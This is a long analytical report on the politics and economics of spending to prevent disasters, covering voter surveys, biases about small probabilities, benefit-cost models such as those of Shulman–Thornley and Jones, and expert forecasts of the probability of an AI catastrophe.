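The experiment shows that suspicion can reduce support for prevention, but it was small and does not show that suspicion decides elections. Healy and Malhotra's county results only partly fit the model. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so voters seem to have ignored the spending more than they punished it.

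### Surveys that find support for prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, questioned the idea that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When asked in 2021 which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents found the risk of corruption and waste a fairly weak reason to prefer relief, which suggests that suspicion of government spending isn't the main obstacle to prevention.

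The survey then described governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support by increasing spending on prevention as by increasing spending on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

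People may vote differently from how they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Legislatures put 11 of these on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022, and voters approved 9 (82%). Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots. One more defeat among the 11 would have removed the difference. Legislators can also choose a good moment to hold the vote, such as just after a disaster.

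In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. By the study's figures, preparedness received about 3% of federal spending on the two between 1985 and 2010. Some respondents first read that more preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness an average of $5.25 million more than the $44.4 million that others gave, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings.

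Respondents also paid little attention to price. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage and varied its cost at random. On a 100-point scale, support was 62.9 when the dam cost $14 million and only 4.8 points higher when it cost $2 million. Living through a disaster had no consistent effect on people's views, whether the researchers measured this by respondents' own accounts or by damage records for where they lived.

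The surveys and the county data can both be right, because survey respondents learn exactly what a governor spent and why, while real voters see relief on the news and may never hear about a strengthened levee. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test this directly, but they found one suggestive case. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democratic share of the vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points better for the party there than in other counties. FEMA had not chosen the communities at random, so the programme may not have caused the difference.

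Legislators seem to misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, while voters want more money for both. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters have less to reward. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the survey's three authors, told officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained, though these conditions are hard for a real project to meet.

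### How people treat small probabilities

Another explanation is that people handle small probabilities badly, sometimes treating them as zero and sometimes becoming alarmed by them. Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance, argued that many people ignore a risk when its probability falls below some threshold. In laboratory experiments published in 1977, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues offered people insurance at a price equal to the expected loss. More people bought it against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, although insurance is most useful when losses are large.

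McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid for insurance against losses of different probabilities. When the chance of loss was 1%, the bids split into two groups, with some people offering nothing and others offering several times the expected loss. Average willingness to pay for protection against a rare event can therefore be far from what almost anyone would pay.

People also have trouble telling small probabilities apart. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave different groups different figures for the yearly risk of death to people living near a chemical plant: 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally dangerous despite the hundredfold difference. Their ratings began to reflect the numbers only when the researchers added detailed comparisons with familiar risks such as car accidents.

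Stating a risk over a longer period can lift it above the threshold below which people ignore it. In a 1978 experiment, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some drivers the chance of a fatal accident on a single trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1%. Only 10% of the first group expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the second, though drivers may not have acted on these intentions. Kunreuther recommended the same approach for floods, since a 1% yearly chance amounts to a 22% chance of at least one flood over 25 years.

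When an outcome is frightening, people can make the opposite mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in 2002, meaning that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad the outcome would be rather than how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock.

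| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose 99-fold, payments rose eighteenfold for the money but by less than half for the shock. Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. They offered only two to three times as much to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 as a risk of 1 in a million. A graphic description of the cancer raised the amounts, especially for the smaller risk.

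Vivid causes have a similar effect. Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther (1993) found that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance that covered only terrorism, but $12.03 for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism. Fear of vivid causes may help explain why the United States spends much more per expected death on counterterrorism than on pandemics. However, these experiments used small stakes or hypothetical choices, and officials who set budgets have staff to calculate probabilities.

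### Is low spending reasonable?

A government that spends little before a disaster may be responding sensibly to uncertain probabilities and other urgent needs. Spending more afterward can also be sensible, because the disaster provides information. If a town has flooded once in 100 years of records, a second flood roughly doubles the estimated frequency. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg similarly argue that voters who turn against an official after a disaster nobody could have prevented may still be rational, because the disaster can reveal how well the official had prepared.

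The effect of a disaster usually fades, which learning alone would not explain, since the flood stays in the records. The economist Justin Gallagher (2014) found that purchases of flood insurance in American communities jumped in the year after a flood and then fell back to their earlier level within about a decade. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Gallagher concluded that people learn from floods but give too little weight to older ones or forget them.

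In January 2005 California officials published a warning that poor levees left the Central Valley exposed to catastrophic flooding. Voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-protection bonds in November 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Katrina showed what a levee failure could do, but it revealed little about the condition of California's levees, which engineers had already described. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, 2% of voters named them as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller.

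In the surveys by Gilens and colleagues, average support for spending more on prevention also fell as Covid receded. It dropped 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, about twice as much as support for relief. Most respondents still preferred prevention, so support for it seems to come only partly from a recent disaster.

Uncertainty about a probability is not alone a reason to spend less. An official who thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% should plan for 1%. Waiting makes sense when better information will arrive soon and cheaply, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. Texas did not have this reason to wait, because its power plants had already frozen twice before 2021.

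Competing needs are harder to rule out as a reason for low spending. They would justify it if the next preparedness project saved less than the same money would save elsewhere, and an average return of several dollars per dollar spent doesn't show how much the next project would save. This explanation is more plausible in some places, such as Memphis, where the stricter earthquake code may do no better than break even. A city council there that hesitated over the cost was not necessarily short-sighted.

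## Economic models: how much a government should spend

Economists and philosophers have also tried to calculate how much a government should spend to prevent catastrophes. Many of their models deal with events much larger than a great earthquake or another Covid. Some would kill billions of people, and others would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which is called an existential catastrophe. Nothing like this has happened, so most of the probabilities in the models are judgments by researchers and forecasters.

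### An ordinary test for an extreme risk

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, concludes that the United States spends much too little on preventing them, even when counting only American lives and using the government's own values and discount rates. Longtermists, who put great weight on humanity's distant future, want governments to do far more because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, but the paper does not rely on that argument.

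*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years it uses Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the chance is the same every decade, it is 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Each American therefore has about a 1% risk of dying this way in the next ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

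Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would reduce the risk.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic plan in the White House's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Network that searches wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
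| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the cost up to $400 billion and assume that the whole package lowers the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, so

expected deaths prevented = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500.

Preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

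Those are their most cautious assumptions. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that gives a benefit of about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. At today's value of $14.2 million per life, even the 0.1-point reduction gives a benefit 3.3 times the cost at a 7% discount rate.

### What the package would achieve

The weakest number is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match everything known about this one, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it removes 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the total risk. That is a modest target, but nobody can test whether the measures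 would meet it, whereas NASA's team could at least simulate how many asteroids a telescope would find.

The package is also mostly about pandemics, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. The $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Someone who doubts that AI is especially dangerous might still accept that the money could do this. The same argument gives little support for spending hundreds of billions on AI safety, because the first projects are likely to be the most useful.

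Shulman and Thornley use an engineered pathogen to illustrate why returns diminish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would cut that risk by 0.5 percentage points. A detection network that halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe would also cut it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points once the laboratories are safer. Adding up separate estimates for each programme therefore overstates what they achieve together.

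The pandemic measures can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the measures cost. The measures must prevent about a fifth of such pandemics to be worth funding on this basis.

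### Would voters accept it?

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democracy would accept no more spending than benefit-cost analysis justifies. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming harm would have to raise consumption taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and would soon lose voters' support. Benefit-cost analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies spending much more than that. For measures that mainly help distant generations, such as refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilisation, Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend only what people are willing to give. At $5 per person, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

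They concede that people find such risks hard to grasp, and that anyone who campaigns for prevention bears most of the burden and gets little of the benefit. Budget history supports their caution. More than half of the package is an extended version of the pandemic plan that Congress declined to fund in 2022. At $40 billion a year, the whole package would cost about 11 times ASPR's 2026 budget.

The case for any one government to pay is also weaker because other countries would benefit without paying. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails their cautious test for the United States alone but could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

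### A hundred thousand dollars a person

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from a VSL of $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person,

which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. The sum is so large because it protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people could pay it gradually. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP.

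Jones compares this with Covid. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Survey respondents put the risk from AI higher than that, so Jones suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In 2020, Jones and two co-authors calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%.

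The comparison is suggestive, but nobody chose to give up 4% in exchange for a known amount of safety. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not measure the risk the precautions removed. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little sign 4% was the right amount.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that people could see who was dying of Covid and knew what they gave up by staying at home, while the danger from AI and the useful investments against it are both less clear. Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel, and cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it.

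### Jones's full model

Willingness to pay is only the most that protection could be worth. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and prevention for a period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. If *s* is the share of income spent on prevention, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

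Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full version lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. If people spend *n* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

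starting risk × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*n*],

where *φ* is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP. Jones's central case sets both at one half and the starting risk at 1%. A full year's GDP then lowers the risk to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. The optimum that Jones reports for this case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, close to everything the federal government collects in tax. The other rows each change one assumption.

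| Assumption | Reported optimum, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
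| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm, either because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. In the central case, for example, optimal spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

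If the other central assumptions hold, optimal spending in Jones's equation rises abruptly, from zero for any risk below about 0.24% to 1% of GDP at a risk of 0.26%.

### The cost of ten years

By Jones's figures, the reported optimum costs more than the protection is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 a person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even eliminating all the risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000.

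The discrepancy comes from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and the equation compares ten years of risk reduction with only one year of lost consumption. If the cost includes all ten years of lost consumption, optimal spending in the central case is zero. With the other central assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the optimum rises to 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The optimum would also be zero in most of the simulations with a risk below 2%.

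The correction lowers the simpler estimate because the 1.8% becomes a share of one year's GDP, about $560 billion in total or $56 billion a year for ten years. The total is similar to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, and far more than governments spend on AI safety.

The result depends mostly on how much it costs to reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. At $10 million a life, the benefit to Americans would equal the $1 trillion spent over ten years if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a starting risk of 1%. Under Jones's central assumptions, the money would remove only about 1% of the risk, so safety work would have to be two to three times as effective as assumed to break even.

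Jones has kept to the larger figures, telling Gilson (2026) in an interview that the right amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

Spending more on AI safety could also increase the risk. In a comment on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, one reader asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The reader said that people who work on AI safety often accuse one another of increasing the danger, and worried about the effect of suddenly spending $100 billion a year.

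### Spending, slowing down and waiting

Lashkari also questions whether a government can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. In Jones's model, AI arrives whatever people spend. In a 2024 paper, Jones had calculated what one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting in return for 10% economic growth. He found that it was 33% for people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, but 2% or less for people who are moderately more risk-averse. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious group would accept about 25%. The spending model therefore leaves out the benefits people would lose if AI were slowed down.

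Lashkari also objects to how Jones handles doubt about the probability itself. Jones averages over the possibilities, but a government that dislikes ambiguity might plan for the worst probability it finds credible, and so spend much more. Lashkari adds that a single decision at the start cannot take into account the information about the danger that will arrive as AI develops. Waiting for information made sense with the asteroid 2024 YR4, but with AI a clear warning might come too late to act on.

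### Is extinction worth the sum of the lives lost?

Jones values the death of everyone as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies would pay on that basis and tests the assumption against American spending on asteroid defense. Chevalier estimates that American efforts since 2015 have halved the 0.00024% yearly chance of an impact that would destroy the country. Over ten years that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths at a cost of about $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 a life. On this estimate, Americans have paid less than a tenth of the usual VSL to avoid extinction.

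The estimate probably understates the cost per life of asteroid defence. It assumes that a city-destroying asteroid would kill all 340 million Americans if it landed anywhere in the country. It also counts the full risk from the largest asteroids. If only the 4% that astronomers have not yet found still pose a threat, the same method gives about $30 million a life. Asteroid spending is therefore poor evidence that governments value lives less when everyone would die at once.

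Chevalier's point about other countries is stronger. An American who stayed at home during Covid mainly reduced their own risk, while American spending on AI safety would protect everyone. Other governments could contribute nothing, or even take more risks with AI to gain an economic advantage.

### Why preventing every catastrophe can be wrong

Jones treats AI as the only threat, but governments have to pay for protection against several at once. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can be wrong to prevent every catastrophe whose prevention passes a benefit-cost test on its own.

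In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future. Welfare is the sum of −1/consumption over the two periods, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
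| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Suppose a country faces two possible catastrophes, and preventing each would cost 35% of consumption. People would give up 40% to prevent either one alone, but the best choice is to prevent only one. After paying for that, they have less left and would give up at most 33% of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. They would give up at most 60% of consumption to prevent both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two amounts simply added together.

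The threat of one catastrophe also makes preventing the other more valuable. People would pay 33% to remove the first threat if it were the only one, but 40% when the second also exists, because a further loss would hurt more if the other catastrophe had already made them poorer.

Starting with the best single project can also lead to the wrong set. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. Preventing A is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Preventing B or C is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. To compare the possible choices, they convert benefits and costs into changes in welfare, where benefits add and costs multiply:

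score = (1 + sum of benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost).

The converted benefit and cost are 1 and 0.5 for A, and 0.6 and 0.25 for B and for C.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A government that could prevent only one catastrophe should choose A, but the best combination of catastrophes to prevent does not include A. The only general way to find the best combination is to compare every possible one.

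Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real threats, using rough estimates of their frequency and damage, and prevention costs of 1% to 4% of consumption forever. Each threat was worth preventing when considered alone. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the best policy was to prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At a higher level, it was to prevent all except earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism.

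This result does not justify current budgets. Public spending on asteroids, pandemics, earthquakes and the grid adds up to about $6 billion a year, or 0.02% of American GDP, and even Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of GDP a year. At that scale, paying for one programme hardly changes what another is worth, so officials can judge each separately. The interaction matters for proposals to spend several percent of GDP, or for a very long list of smaller ones. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces many small threats. Preventing any one of them alone would be worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, but society should stop after preventing 17.

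### When the extremes dominate

All of these models assume that expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm, is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that it may not be. Scientists have too little evidence about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide to rule out extreme outcomes.

Suppose a scientist has a few measurements from a bell curve but does not know how wide the curve is. Because it could be much wider than the measurements suggest, a careful forecast has to give extreme values a higher probability than any single bell curve would. Statisticians call this higher probability of extremes a fat tail. The dispute over which curve to fit to solar storms is about the same problem.

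The next table shows why the tail matters. Harm is 1 divided by the share of consumption left, as in Martin and Pindyck's first example, and the probabilities are invented.

| Consumption left | Harm | Chance, fat tail | Chance × harm | Chance, thin tail | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.40 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

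With the thin tail, each step towards disaster adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the total soon levels off. With the fat tail, each step adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". In the limit, people would give up almost everything they have today to reduce the risk. This effect can easily outweigh discounting.

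Nordhaus (2010), an economist who had built one of the standard models of climate policy, replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities fall slowly enough and people are sufficiently risk-averse. The table shows why both conditions are necessary. If harm rises with the logarithm of the loss, the contributions from the same fat-tailed probabilities shrink quickly, from 0.023 to 0.009 to 0.003. Accepting the theorem without limits would also mean paying almost any price to remove an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, and people do not behave that way.

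Weitzman accepted that something has to limit the sum, and he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical form of the argument (Weitzman 2011). Nobody can live on 0.1% of an American's consumption, about $56 a year, so the worst outcome is death, and the harm stops growing there. The sum is then finite, but it depends heavily on the probability of the worst outcome and the value placed on avoiding it, both of which are poorly known.

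Other models contain such limits, sometimes without much discussion. Glennerster and colleagues capped the severity of pandemics at a level based on the 1918 flu, which leaves out an engineered virus that could kill a third of humanity. Martin and Pindyck's calculation gives a finite answer only if the probability of a loss falls fast enough as its size grows. These limits make the calculations workable, but they can exclude the outcomes that matter most.

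### Scaling up the value of a life

Economists usually derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from risks of about 1 in 10,000. Jones multiplies it by 1%, a risk a hundred times larger. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, so at some level of risk, multiplying by the VSL must overstate what people would pay.

Jones's own assumptions about how satisfaction rises with income give an idea of where. The table shows the most that an average American consumer, with $56,000 a year and 40 years to live, would pay to remove each risk.

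| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Paying over ten years | Paying in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $990 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,900 | $8,500 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $85,000 | $36,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $360,000 | $53,000 |

Simple multiplication overstates the value of removing a 1% risk by about a sixth if people can pay over ten years, but by a factor of almost three if they have to pay at once. For a 10% risk, it is badly wrong in both cases. These errors arise because simple multiplication, including the calculation that gives $100,000, ignores the fall in people's consumption as they pay. Jones's model accounts for that fall.

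Survey answers suggest a much lower figure. The law students Sunstein surveyed offered only two to three times as much to remove a risk ten times larger. If that pattern held from 0.01% to 1%, a person who would pay $1,000 for the smaller reduction would pay $4,000 to $9,000 for the larger one. Economists usually treat such answers as a failure to understand small probabilities. A government that based its spending on these answers would value the same life differently depending on how it divided up the risk.

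The usual VSL may also be too low for a catastrophe, because people might pay extra to protect their families and society as well as themselves, and because deaths would come with economic collapse. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) uses the VSL and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption, partly because of the risk to the economy. Their 2015 paper treats the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as losing the same share of consumption. Neither result settles whether extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

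A government rarely has to value removing a whole 1% risk, because real programmes remove only small parts of it. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 a person and lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade. That is 1 in 18,000 a year, which is smaller than the job risks used to estimate the VSL. The scaling problem therefore has little effect on their calculation, although it limits what anyone can conclude from the $100,000 figure.

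They also repeat the calculation using a medical spending threshold of $100,000 per year of healthy life instead of the VSL. With the 7% discount rate, a 0.1-point reduction in risk is then worth about $412 billion. This exceeds the package's cost by only $12 billion, so the package would no longer be worth its cost if it reduced the risk even slightly less than they assume.

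## Surveys and forecasts: how likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be

The economic models need a probability for an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley used Toby Ord's 10% over a century, and Jones started from 1%. Every such figure is a person's stated judgment, and these judgments vary enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%, given by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively.

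Surveys and forecasting panels collect answers from larger groups. They cover events ranging from human extinction down to an accident that kills 50 people, which is too small to count as a catastrophe.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel includes experts, such as AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

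Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
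| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The 2021 Texas freeze did about $100 billion in damage, so an event like this need not be a catastrophe.

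*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 826 people invited by email or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) took part. The other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

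For each AI risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was in the five years to September 2030. The highest level meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the average estimated chance of reaching that level was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The largest average was 21.5% (margin of error 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%. The 24 figures can't be added together because the risks overlap.

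LEAP's experts gave a lower probability for a less severe event. They thought that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62% above, that is about 16% by 2031 for AI harms of every kind. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single kind of harm, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. However, they could also count damage to democracy, and Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few high answers can raise a lot, while the LEAP figures are medians. The choice of experts probably matters too, since many Delphi experts had volunteered and each rated only the risks they specialised in.

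People who choose to work on AI danger, or to attend events about it, give far higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers from the AI safety community gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

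### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The most widely quoted figure, 5%, comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered. It asked 1,321 of the respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question did not specify a time period.

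AI Impacts randomly gave the other respondents one of two variants of the question. The variant that added "within the next 100 years" had the same median, 5%, and a mean of 14.4%. The variant that asked about humans losing control of advanced AI had a median of 10%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

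Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Refusals like his could leave a group of respondents more worried than the profession as a whole. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but we don't know what the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

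In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Their median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 remained far apart.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
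| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 3% | 0.38% |

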